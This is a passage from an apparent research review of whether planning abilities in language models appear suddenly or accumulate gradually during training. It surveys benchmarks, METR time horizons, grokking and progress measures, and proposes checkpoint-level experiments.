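The evidence favours training to reason as the main cause of the large step. With ordinary names, LLaMA 3.1 405B solved 63% of the problems and the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 solved 34%, but with misleading names they solved only 0.8% and 0%. So greater size, along with whatever else changed between the two versions, brought almost no progress on the disguised problems. By contrast, o1-mini did slightly worse than LLaMA 3.1 405B with ordinary names but solved more than twenty times as many problems with misleading ones. GPT-4o had solved none of the disguised problems, and Valmeekam and colleagues guessed that o1 was built on a modified version of it. If so, nearly all of the improvement came from the later training. Corrêa and colleagues likewise think GPT-5's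 leap is probably due to its training on problems that require reasoning.

Newer results also show that a later or larger model isn't necessarily better. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested several models on four PlanBench tests without giving them a planner. On Mystery Blocksworld, Gemini-3-flash scored 97% and GPT-5.4 scored 33%. Averaged over the four tests, GPT-5.4 scored 28%, while GPT-5-mini, an older and cheaper model, scored 77%. Differences in how much reasoning the models wrote out might explain these results, since users can turn off GPT-5.4's written reasoning, as Xu and colleagues did for the star graphs. A language model graded the answers, and regrading the same answers changed GPT-5.4's score on Mystery Blocksworld by up to six points, far too little to explain the gap.

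Reasoning models seem to do better because they have learned how to use their text, for example by checking a step or abandoning a bad start. Writing more is not enough on its own, since GPT-4 gained almost nothing on ordinary Blocksworld when its prompt told it to write out every state. These comparisons include only finished models, so they don't rule out that this learning was gradual.

### Two abilities behind one score

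A single planning score may combine abilities that grow at different rates. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such abilities in the answers of eleven open models with up to 27 billion parameters. They used ACPBench Hard, which has eight kinds of question about planning problems. These include listing the actions that are possible now, finding the first illegal step in a plan, and naming a fact that can never become true. Each model answered both directly and after written reasoning, and most also worked with a set of files for recording their search.

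The researchers analysed the answers with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates pupils' abilities and the difficulty of questions from a table of right and wrong answers. In the version that fitted best, the probability of a correct answer is

σ(θ₁ − *b*₁) × σ(θ₂ − *b*₂), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*))

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's two abilities, and *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the difficulty of the question on each. Because the two factors multiply, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. A version in which the abilities could compensate for each other fitted hardly better than a single ability did. (Versions with three or four abilities predicted unseen answers slightly better than two, but not by enough to justify the added complexity.)

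Huang and colleagues distinguish operational reasoning, which covers whether an action is legal and what it changes, from structural enumeration, which covers what can be reached from a given state and what every successful plan must pass through. Operational reasoning rose steeply with model size, with a coefficient of 4.34 per unit of log size, compared with 0.07 for structural enumeration. Writing out the reasoning raised operational reasoning by 1.81 and lowered structural enumeration by 0.39.

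A score can rise even if structural ability doesn't. The table uses the study's average difficulties for two kinds of question and holds θ₂ at zero.

| Operational ability θ₁ | Finding the first illegal step | Finding an unreachable fact |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1% | 7% |
| 0 | 15% | 31% |
| 3 | 68% | 37% |
| 6 | 83% | 38% |

The score for unreachable facts rises more than fivefold and then levels off because the second factor limits it. Someone who saw only the first two rows might conclude that the model was learning to search.

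Several experiments support this interpretation of the second ability. Qwen3.5-27B could use the results of a search much better than it could set one up. It answered 57% of questions about reachability correctly with ordinary written reasoning, and 70% when the researchers gave it a complete list of what could be reached. When they asked it to write a program that would produce such a list, its accuracy fell to 35%, mostly because the programs encoded the problem wrongly or enumerated the wrong states.

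The evidence that structural ability is flat has limits. Models answered only about 3% of questions correctly when asked to find an action that can never become possible. This is one of the question types that depend most on structural ability, but it was so hard that an improvement would hardly show in the scores. Where small models have weak operational ability, that weakness keeps the whole product low, which makes structural ability hard to estimate. The size coefficients are also associations across different models, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that structural ability might emerge in larger models than they tested. The much larger models in Corrêa and colleagues' study solved many long puzzles with disguised names, which would be surprising without some improvement in structural ability. Structural ability that looks flat up to 27 billion parameters could rise sharply in larger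 models, or it could already be rising too slowly to see in these ones.

### How small errors limit long plans

Longer plans don't necessarily come from better planning. The earlier formula for plans with independent errors also gives the longest plan, of *H* steps, that a model can complete at a chosen success rate *s*. Setting *p*^*H* equal to *s* and taking logarithms gives *H* × ln *p* = ln *s*, so

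*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to argue that small gains in accuracy can still be valuable when accuracy is already high.

| Success rate per step *p* | Plan length at 50% success | Plan length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 |
| 0.995 | 138 | 45 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 |
| 0.9999 | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Raising *p* from 0.99 to 0.995 would barely change the score on a test of single steps, but it doubles the length of plan the model can complete. For *p* close to 1, *H* at 50% success is roughly 0.69 / (1 − *p*), so halving the error rate doubles *H*. If training methods halve the error rate at regular intervals, the length of completed plans grows exponentially, without any model getting better at deciding what to do.

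The paper's experiments isolated execution by giving models the plan and the knowledge they needed, so that they only had to carry out the steps. Larger models carried out many more steps correctly, even when smaller ones were perfect on a single step. The error rate rose once a model's own earlier mistakes were in the text. Increasing model size did not fix this, but models trained to reason largely avoided it. A model that stopped being misled by its own errors could suddenly complete much longer tasks, and this too would be due to better execution.

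### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks in human working time. It records how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through one half. The fitted curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, so it has the form

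success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *t* is the task length, *h* is the horizon and *k* sets the steepness. A model with a horizon of one hour and a *k* of 1 would complete 80% of fifteen-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. In that data, the horizon had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every 196 days over the whole period since 2019. METR changed its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Its newest usable figure, from May, is at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable because too few of its present tasks are long enough.

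A smooth trend in these horizons is weak evidence that planning grew smoothly. The logistic curve is smooth whatever the results look like, and it reduces each model's performance to a single length. Two models could therefore have the same horizon for different reasons. One might fail on long tasks because it makes occasional small errors. The other might complete every task of the kinds it has learned and fail all others, and longer tasks more often include something it hasn't learned. The logarithmic axis also makes large jumps look small. If a new mechanism made the horizon eight times longer, the jump would appear as three doublings, which take under nine months at the recent rate.

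The faster doubling since 2024 roughly coincides with the arrival of models trained to reason, but developers changed many other things in those years, so this training may not be the cause. The change is also an increase in growth rate rather than a sudden jump. METR measures tasks by how long they take humans, which is different from how far ahead a model must plan. A model can run code, read the error message and try again, so it might finish a ten-hour task without ever looking more than a few steps ahead.

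### Collapse on larger puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported that accuracy dropped sharply as puzzles required deeper planning. They tested ordinary and reasoning models on four puzzles of adjustable size, including Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks one at a time and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. On the easiest versions, ordinary models did about as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on harder versions, but beyond a certain size the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. Near that size, the reasoning models also began to write less, although they had room to write more.

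Compounding errors alone can produce a steep fall in success on Tower of Hanoi when results are plotted against the number of disks, because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves required. A stack of *n* disks needs at least 2^*n* − 1 moves. A model with a success rate of 0.999 per move would solve 88% of seven-disk puzzles, which take 127 moves, but only 36% with ten disks and 2% with twelve.

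Lawsen (2025) replied, in *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking*, that some failures came from the test, partly because the models ran out of space to write. At ten tokens per move, the 32,767 moves for fifteen disks would take about 330,000 tokens, several times the models' limit of 64,000. Models could write a short program that prints the moves when asked for one. This shows that they knew the method, although it is so well known that they may just have remembered it. The output limit also doesn't easily explain failures at ten disks, where the moves would take only about 10,000 tokens.

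Lawsen's other objection was that a river-crossing puzzle can't be solved with six or more pairs of passengers and a boat that holds three, so models were marked wrong for failing to do something impossible. That objection is clearly right, but it doesn't cover the smaller versions. Shojaee and colleagues found that a model which could solve five-disk Tower of Hanoi, with 31 moves, failed on a solvable river crossing with 11. Neither compounding errors nor lack of output space can explain that. The crossing requires the player to bring people back at the right moments, and models have probably seen far fewer solutions to it.

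Later models can solve harder problems. La Malfa and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini solved 73% of their Tower of Hanoi problems without a planner, and they cite this as evidence against the claim that language models can't solve the hard ones. A collapse at one problem size therefore depends on the model and the test, and even an abrupt collapse doesn't necessarily show that the underlying mechanism has reached its limit.

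### The "aha moment" in reinforcement learning

All these results compare finished models. To see how written planning develops, researchers need to follow one model through reinforcement learning, the stage at which developers reward it for correct answers. The best-known account is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek trained R1-Zero directly from a base model, and its answers grew longer as training went on. At an intermediate checkpoint, the model interrupted its solution to an algebra problem, wrote "Wait" and "aha moment", and went back over its steps. A later version of the paper describes a sudden increase in the model's use of "wait".

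However, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that the base model behind R1-Zero already wrote reflections of this kind before any reinforcement learning. It also found that the training algorithm was biased towards longer wrong answers, so growing length is not by itself a sign of deeper thought.

A behaviour that is rare in the base model can still seem to appear suddenly. Suppose a model checks its work in a share *q* of its answers, checking always raises the reward by the same amount, and a single internal score *z* determines *q* through the usual logistic curve. Training raises *z* in proportion to *q*(1 − *q*), and *q* itself changes by *q*(1 − *q*) for each unit of *z*. In suitable units of time,

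d*q*/d*t* = *q*²(1 − *q*)²

If the model starts out checking its work in one answer out of a thousand, it takes about 905 units of time to reach 1% of answers, another 95 to reach 10%, and only 13 more to reach half. A graph of how often the model writes "wait" would be nearly flat for most of that time and then rise sharply. The model could check its work from the start, so no new ability has formed.

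In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) let models attempt each problem many times and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. Models trained with reinforcement learning did better with one attempt, but with enough attempts their base models caught up and often overtook them. A base model that solves a problem 2% of the time has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent attempts. If training raises the single-attempt rate from 2% to 80%, the benchmark score will jump even though the model could already solve the problem. The results are good evidence that training made existing solutions more likely in the models they studied, but they don't show whether longer training or harder problems would produce new ones.

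### Execution first, strategy later

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* that reinforcement learning has two phases. In their account, a model first becomes reliable at carrying out steps such as calculations, and then improves mainly by exploring different strategies. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes this change as a shift from procedural to strategic planning.

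To measure this, they separated execution words, which carry out a step, from strategic phrases, which direct the solution, such as by announcing a different approach or a return to an earlier result. Early in training, the model quickly became more certain of its execution words. Its strategic phrases continued to grow more varied as its accuracy and the length of its answers increased.

These curves measure wording, which is only indirect evidence of planning. A model can write that it is changing its approach and then repeat the old one, or change its approach without mentioning it in the text. A wider variety of strategic phrases could also mean that the model tries more strategies without getting better at choosing among them. Accuracy rises at the same time, but as with the Sokoban checkpoints, this is only weak support for the measure. The measure would be more convincing if replacing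 a strategic phrase partway through a solution changed the steps that followed.

The order of the two phases might also follow from how the reward works. Suppose a model picks a workable strategy with probability *q*, then has to carry out 20 steps, each correct with probability *e*. It earns the reward with probability *q* × *e*^20. When *e* is 0.9, raising *q* from 0.3 to 0.6 adds under 4 percentage points to the success rate. When *e* is 0.99, the same increase adds about 25 points. The training signal for better strategy is therefore almost seven times stronger once execution is reliable, so strategy would tend to improve second even if both abilities strengthened steadily throughout.

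## Which observations would distinguish a switch from gradual accumulation

A continuous metric removes one source of false jumps, but behaviour can still change sharply while the mechanism behind it grows slowly. Suppose two computations in a network compete to choose its next action. One is a planning circuit (a group of components that work together) with strength *c*. The other is a heuristic, a rule of thumb that ignores later steps, with a fixed strength of 0.5. Let the network choose the planned action with probability

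1 / (1 + exp(−10(*c* − 0.5)))

| Strength of the circuit *c* | Probability of the planned action | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.02 | −4 |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | −2 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 4 |

As *c* rises steadily from 0.3 to 0.7, the probability rises from 0.12 to 0.88, even though the score has no threshold. The factor of 10 determines how heavily the probability is weighted toward the stronger computation. If the factor were 50, the probability would rise by the same amount as *c* went from only 0.46 to 0.54.

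The probability can rise even if the planning circuit does not change. If *c* stays at 0.6 while the heuristic weakens from 0.8 to 0.4, the probability again rises from 0.12 to 0.88.

The example with growing *c* combines accumulation with a switch, because the circuit forms gradually but takes over from the heuristic within a fairly short stretch. Researchers therefore have to date the circuit's formation and its takeover of the behaviour separately. Barez and colleagues likewise warn that internal and behavioural transitions need not happen together or be equally abrupt. In the predictions below, "switch" means that the circuit both forms and takes over quickly. Slow formation followed by a quick takeover is a third possibility, which researchers have found in small networks.

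### Closely spaced checkpoints

If researchers save checkpoints often enough, every change looks gradual, because each update alters the weights only slightly. A more useful test is to compare how long the planning circuit takes to grow with how long the behaviour takes to change. In a switch, both should happen in the same short stretch of training, whereas in gradual accumulation the circuit should grow over a much longer period than the change in behaviour.

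One way to compare them is to time how long each takes to rise from 10% to 90% of its final value. If *c* grows at a constant rate from 0 to 1, it takes 80% of training. The probability takes 44%, or 9% if the factor is 50. It also helps to plot log odds alongside probabilities. In the example the log odds rise in a straight line, whereas a sudden change in *c* would produce a step in both plots.

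Wide gaps between checkpoints can hide whether a change was sudden or gradual. *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) tracked two measures of Pythia-1.4B's internal states across 19 checkpoints, and both jumped between steps 256 and 512. That interval is under 0.2% of the full run, but it contains no checkpoints, so the two measures could have changed steadily over all 256 steps or within ten of them. A third measure, the contraction rate, began to rise without a comparable jump, and none of the three is a measure of planning.

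Software for finding transitions can also report one where growth is steady. Change-point detection looks for the checkpoint where a series of results changes most clearly, and it can find one even in a straight line. Fitting two flat levels to the line, one for each half, removes 75% of the squared error that a single flat level leaves. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) uses this method to study a model's ability to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, with checkpoints at steps 100, 350, 1,250 and so on up to 30,800. A fair test for a switch has to compare how well a sudden jump and a steady slope fit the results. It also has to use the actual training steps, since unevenly spaced checkpoints can distort the shape of the curve.

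*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti et al., 2026), which Baherwani and colleagues mention, describes a method for detecting breakthroughs that don't show up in a smooth loss curve. Researchers could use such a method to decide when during training to save more checkpoints, but they would still have to find out what changed inside the network.

### Progress during a plateau

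If planning appears through a switch, a progress measure should stay flat while the score is on its plateau, then jump when the behaviour appears. If the circuit forms gradually, the measure should rise while the score is still near its floor.

The best-known example of hidden progress comes from grokking, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later, quite suddenly, gets new ones right. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113 (the remainder after dividing the sum by 113). It soon perfectly fitted the 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs used for training, but it did badly on the rest until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

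The researchers worked out how the finished network does the sum. It turns each number into positions on circles, adds the angles and reads off the answer, using waves of five particular frequencies. They then went back through training with two measures based on this method:

- Restricted loss deletes everything from the network's output except the waves at those five frequencies. It falls as the general method improves.
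- Excluded loss deletes only those waves, and it uses the training pairs. It rises as the network comes to depend on the general method instead of its memory.

For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorized the training pairs. Between 1,400 and 9,400 epochs, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, although the ordinary losses on training pairs and new pairs hardly changed. Between 9,400 and 14,000 epochs, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) removed the memorized answers, and the loss on new pairs suddenly dropped. The circuit therefore formed over about 8,000 epochs before the drop.

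*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) places the jump at the point where the general algorithm becomes competitive with the memorized one, which had been obscuring it with noise. This resembles the competition example, except that the memorized algorithm also weakens.

Grokking is an imperfect model for the plateaus in planning, though. When Nanda and colleagues gave their networks enough training data, the losses on training pairs and new pairs fell sharply at about the same time. Many of the path-finding networks described earlier also trained on new graphs throughout, so they had little chance to memorize.

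The task in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) is a closer match. A network receives *n* random bits and must determine whether the number of ones among *k* of them is odd or even, without being given the positions of those *k* bits. A network that has found all but one of the relevant bits still does no better than guessing, much as one missing link reduces an answer on a star graph to a guess. The networks received new examples at every training step. For most of the networks tested, the error barely changed for a long time and then fell rapidly.

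The largest change in any weight since the start of training grew steadily during the plateau. Weights move in any training run, so movement alone does not show progress towards a solution. As a control, the researchers also trained on noise, where there was nothing to learn, and the measure behaved differently. A planning study could use a similar control by training a network on star graphs with randomly reassigned targets.

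Barak and colleagues solved the training of one simplified network exactly. Each relevant weight grows in proportion to the product of the others, as in the earlier toy calculation for star graphs. At least in that network, training produces the plateau and jump without random search.

They also found evidence against random search that doesn't require looking inside a network. If each attempt has the same chance of success, the first success is more likely to come on the first attempt than on any later one. But in a million training runs of one small network, none succeeded much sooner than usual. The same check would help with star graphs, where random search and hidden strengthening of the lookups predict similar learning curves. If random search ended the plateau, about 10 runs in 100 should end it within the first tenth of the average waiting time. If the lookups have to strengthen first,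 hardly any should, unless some runs start with unusually strong lookups.

Even a good progress measure can give the wrong date for when an ability forms. Nanda and colleagues chose their five frequencies by studying the finished network, so their measures could miss an earlier version of the method that used other frequencies. Measures based on the Sokoban channels have the same weakness, because researchers labelled those channels by their final roles. A measure can also create a jump, as the normalized index for those channels did. The progress measures for grokking rose before the network's performance jumped, but Nanda and colleagues could not use them to predict when the jump would come.

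### Removing the circuit at each checkpoint

A circuit can exist before the network uses it. To find out when behaviour starts to depend on the circuit, researchers can remove it at every checkpoint and measure how much worse the network's planned actions become. If planning switches on suddenly, removal should have almost no effect before the onset and nearly the full effect soon after, whereas with gradual accumulation the effect should grow throughout training.

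The choice between probability and log odds also affects whether the model's dependence on the circuit looks sudden. In the competition example, removing the circuit when *c* is 0.3 lowers the probability of the planned action from 0.12 to 0.007, a loss of 11 percentage points. Removing it when *c* is 0.7 lowers the probability by 87 points, which looks like a sudden increase in dependence. In log odds, the losses are 3 and 7, in proportion to the circuit's strength.

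Removing a planning circuit may have little effect if a second circuit can do the same job, as with the two rhyme routes in Gemma-3-27B. If a network developed two such routes, one after the other, removing the older one would have a large effect early in training and a small effect later, even though the network had become better at planning. The effect can also be misleadingly large if the removed components do something unrelated to planning as well, so the test needs a comparison with random components of similar size.

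### Boosting the circuit before the onset

If a weak planning circuit exists before the onset, strengthening it should make the behaviour appear early. In the competition example, doubling a circuit's strength from 0.3 to 0.6 raises the probability of the planned action from 0.12 to 0.73. If the circuit forms only at a switch, this intervention can't work before then because there is no circuit to strengthen.

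Finding the smallest boost that works would be more informative than testing a single boost. If the heuristic has strength 0.5, a circuit of strength 0.1 needs a fivefold boost to match it, one of 0.25 needs a twofold boost, and one of 0.4 needs only a 1.25-fold boost. So if planning accumulates gradually, the necessary boost should fall steadily during training. Hanna and Ameisen's fivefold boost corrected many failures in the mid-sized Qwen-3 models, which shows that those models already had something to amplify. Testing a series of smaller boosts would have shown how far each model was from succeeding without help.

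Researchers should boost only what the checkpoint already contains, because adding a plan from a later checkpoint may supply the ability instead of revealing it. Baherwani and colleagues' transplant of later attention patterns into earlier Pythia checkpoints falls between supplying and revealing, because it does not show that weak versions of the patterns already existed. Before the jump in the model's ability to continue a repeated sequence, two of the heads they examined attended almost uniformly. Afterwards, one attended to the previous token and the other to the token to copy, and the model needed both to do the task.

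This pair works much like an induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came next. Baherwani and colleagues cite *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) for the finding that such heads sharply improve the use of patterns in a prompt within a short window of training. Induction heads are therefore a precedent for a mechanism that forms quickly, but a limited one, because copying from earlier text requires no information about future steps.

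Researchers can also supply the missing piece during training. Baherwani and colleagues nudged the attention of the small network that learns which input bits determine each output towards the correct bits, and it learned smoothly and almost at once. In a second task, where the network had to find a few relevant cells in a long sequence, longer sequences normally meant longer plateaus. With the nudge, the plateau lasted only about 100 steps whatever the length. Nudging a star-graph network's attention along the path back from the target would show whether its plateau is mostly time spent learning where to look, but not whether the network normally learns this quickly or slowly.

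### Gains on untrained depths

A network that suddenly acquires a general method for tracing paths should improve at the same time on problem depths it was trained on and depths it wasn't. If it instead adds one lookup after another, the maximum depth it can solve should increase one step at a time. Researchers would therefore need to test every checkpoint on problems deeper than those in its training data.

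High accuracy at the trained depth cannot replace this test. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. One-layer networks were perfect at the lengths they had trained on but failed on the longer sums at every width tested.

Gradual strengthening can also produce simultaneous gains if the network uses the same component for every step. Suppose its success rate on each lookup rises from 0.80 to 0.95, and the lookups succeed independently.

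| Depth | Success at 0.80 per lookup | Success at 0.95 per lookup |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | 86% |
| 6 | 26% | 74% |
| 9 | 13% | 63% |

Changing one quantity improves performance at every depth at once. The Sokoban network, which reuses its weights on every tick, works somewhat like this. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that extend its routes by 1.4, it could solve even a 40-by-40 level. A sudden gain on untrained depths therefore suggests that the network has a general method. Whether that method arrived suddenly depends on how fast the gain came and how well the individual lookups were performing beforehand.

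### Two clusters of outcomes across seeds

Zhao and colleagues tested how much a scaling curve depends on the random seed. They trained networks of many widths and depths on the addition task, using 200 seeds at each size. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, with some runs doing well on 40-digit sums and others failing. By choosing which seeds to plot, they could show either a sudden jump with size or a nearly straight line, even though all the networks trained on the same data in the same way.

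As model size increased, the most common score jumped, but the average over all seeds rose more smoothly. The share of successful runs and the average score of those runs both increased gradually over most of the range.

A smooth average can thus come from runs that each either succeed or fail. For illustration, suppose that a successful run scores 90 and a failed one scores 5:

| Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
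|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | 5 |
| 20% | 22 | 5 |
| 40% | 39 | 5 |
| 60% | 56 | 90 |
| 80% | 73 | 90 |
| 95% | 86 | 90 |

No run scores 39 or 56. With only one network per size, the jump could appear at almost any size, as in the graph-search experiments, and the score could rise, fall and rise again as size increases.

Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted digit of each answer. The results still clustered, so all-or-nothing scoring did not produce the clusters.

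They also found a sudden change in the clusters. Every run failed in the smallest networks, but a group of highly successful runs appeared once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads per layer. They take this to be the minimum capacity for the task. The successful runs appeared at a smaller size than the jump in the most common score, so with only one run at each size, they would probably have overestimated the threshold.

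To avoid training hundreds of language models from scratch, Zhao and colleagues took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, randomized the final attention layer and the output layer, and continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5% of the data, most runs of the smaller model scored near zero. At 10%, the runs formed two clusters, one near zero and one at or above 25%, the level of guessing. At more than 20%, every run reached about that level. The clusters remained when the researchers measured the loss on the answers instead of accuracy. The larger model consistently reached the level of guessing or better with 10% MMLU data.

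These clusters differ mainly in whether a model has learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, which has little to do with planning. The models also shared nearly all their pretrained weights, so the experiment probably understates how much independently trained models would differ.

In a planning study, two clusters would show that few runs end training with a half-working solution, but not that each successful run learned the task through a switch. In the toy calculation for star graphs, gradual strengthening alone produces two clusters. At depth four, a run whose lookups start at strength *a* needs (1/*a*² − 1)/2 units of time to learn the task. If starting strengths are spread evenly between 0.1 and 0.2 and training stops after 30 units, about 26% of the runs end with a skill below 0.1, 72% with a skill above 0.9, and only 2% in between. Runs spend most of their time on the plateau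 and very little on the climb, so few are climbing when training ends.

This explanation fits Zhao and colleagues' addition networks less well, because the researchers trained them until they stopped improving on sums of the lengths used in training. The failed runs had probably settled on a different method. A third experiment, on turning statements into questions, supports this reading. The networks tended to apply either a rule based on sentence structure, which scored 100% on the test sentences, or a rule based on word order, which scored 0%. Researchers can tell different methods from unfinished learning by training the failed runs further and examining what they compute.

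### Sharpening as systems grow

A physical phase transition is perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system, so physicists compare finite systems of several sizes and check whether the transition narrows as size increases. This method is called finite-size scaling. If planning appeared through a phase transition, its onset should be narrower in larger networks. It seems the onset's relative width should stay roughly constant if planning accumulated steadily.

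Comparisons between network sizes have to allow for larger networks learning faster. Suppose a small network begins to plan at step 10,000 and takes 2,000 steps to reach its full planning ability, while a large one begins at step 5,000 and takes 1,000. The large network's curve is steeper, but both transitions last 20% as long as the training before them. If onset times vary less among large networks, averaging over seeds will also make their curve steeper, even if no single run is.

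Even if a transition really does sharpen, the circuit behind it may have formed gradually. For the simplified parity network, Barak and colleagues proved that the share of training time during which the error falls from 49% to zero shrinks as the input length *n* grows, provided at least three bits matter. With four relevant bits, the bound on this share falls in proportion to 1/*n*. The transition becomes sharper relative to total training time, even though the relevant weights grow continuously throughout. A transition that failed to sharpen would still count against a phase transition in the physical sense.

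The claim in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* has not been tested this way, and the paper leaves finite-size scaling to future work. Its evidence comes from networks of one size, 3.6 million parameters, trained with five random seeds to write Shakespeare one character at a time. Around steps 230 to 250 of 600, the average length of correctly spelled words rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 characters, and the number of different misspelled words peaked and then fell. The loss curves had no visible jump.

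The paper's main measure is the index of dispersion, the variance of a count divided by its mean. The researchers split the text into 21-word windows and counted the correct and incorrect words in each. Over training, the index for correct words fell from about 1 to well below 1, and the index for incorrect words rose towards 1. The paper presents this flip as a coordinated reorganization.

The same flip would appear if each word were correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, and *p* increased. The index would be 1 − *p* for correct words and *p* for incorrect ones. As *p* rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the first index would fall from 0.9 to 0.1 and the second would rise from 0.1 to 0.9, whether the network improved quickly or slowly. The paper also reports that the index for correct words briefly moved back towards 1 during the transition, which could mean that the share of correct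 words dipped.

The researchers interpret the temporary burst of misspellings as a sign that the network was crossing a barrier between two stable states. But there are 676 possible two-letter strings and 17,576 three-letter ones, so a network that begins to write longer words has many more ways to get them wrong. By default, the network also wrote its most likely next character every time, so a small change in its probabilities could alter much of the text. Continuous metrics are meant to avoid this kind of threshold.

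Word length rose quickly and at about the same time across the seeds, so something may well have changed fast. But none of the measures concerns planning. A network can learn to write "u" after "yo" by ordinary next-character prediction, without using any information about later characters.

### The planning studies against these tests

In the table, "yes" means the researchers made the observation during training. "End" means they studied only finished networks, and "sizes" means they compared finished models of different sizes. A dash means they report no such test.

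| Study | Close checkpoints, continuous score | Progress measure | Removing or editing the circuit | Boosting it | Untrained depths | Many seeds | Sharpening with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, star graphs | yes | end | – | – | end | – | – |
| Saparov and colleagues, graph search | partly | end | end | – | end | yes | – |
| Bush and colleagues, Sokoban | partly | yes | end | – | – | – | – |
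| Taufeeque and colleagues, Sokoban | partly | yes | end | end | end | end, five networks | – |
| Jenner and colleagues and Cruz, chess | – | end | end | – | – | – | – |
| Hanna and Ameisen, Qwen-3 | – | sizes | sizes | sizes | – | – | – |
| Ma and Rui, rhymes | – | sizes | sizes | – | – | – | – |
| Maar and colleagues, rhymes | – | – | sizes | – | – | – | – |

The study by Saparov and colleagues is rated "partly" on checkpoints because its training curves combine all the lookaheads. The Sokoban studies have fairly closely spaced checkpoints, but their behavioural score counts only completed levels.

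None of these studies removed or boosted a planning circuit at successive checkpoints of one network. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* proposes that an ability is most convincingly emergent if a simple internal circuit tracks it, if changing the circuit changes the behaviour, and if the circuit explains the behaviour without reference to the individual weights. The Sokoban work meets much of that standard. But a circuit could meet it whether it formed quickly or over the whole of training, so meeting it does not show whether planning appeared suddenly or gradually.

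### An experiment that would combine them

The small star-graph transformer is a good place to start, because researchers could afford to train it hundreds of times.

Researchers could train 100 networks with different random seeds on depth three alone and another 100 on a mixture of depths two to four. Giving both groups the same number of new graphs would separate the effect of mixing depths from the effect of fresh data. If they record the order of the examples and make the computation exactly repeatable, they can train each network once, find the jump, and then rerun that stretch while saving every update.

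At each checkpoint, they would make four kinds of measurement:

- the log odds of the right first node against the strongest wrong neighbour, separately for each depth and including depths outside the training data
- the strength of each backward lookup, taken as the attention from one edge to the edge before it on the correct branch, added up over all heads
- the fall in log odds when they cut that attention
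- the smallest boost to the existing attention that makes the network answer correctly

Researchers should fix the definition of a lookup using some of the seeds and apply it to the others, so that they don't tailor the measure to the jump it is supposed to explain. To guard against false signs of progress, they could compare their results with those from a network trained on randomly reassigned targets, and with the effects of cutting and boosting randomly chosen attention links.

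Three observations together would be strong evidence for a switch: the lookups stay at the level of the comparison network until the jump, no modest boost works before it, and all the lookups then strengthen within the few updates in which the behaviour changes. If the lookups instead strengthen through most of the plateau and the necessary boost falls steadily, the network has been accumulating the ability. The takeover could still be quick, and cutting the lookups would then begin to matter much later than they became measurable. Results might also differ between seeds, so researchers should classify each run before averaging.

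To test whether the transition sharpens as networks grow, researchers could repeat the experiment with wider and deeper networks and divide each run's training steps by its own onset time. For Sokoban, they could apply the two-route test to existing checkpoints.

Language models would be harder to test. Pythia's published checkpoints cover ten training runs at each of several sizes up to 410 million parameters. But the smallest models in which Maar and colleagues found signs of planning have 1 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that models with 410 million or fewer plan rhymes strongly enough to measure.
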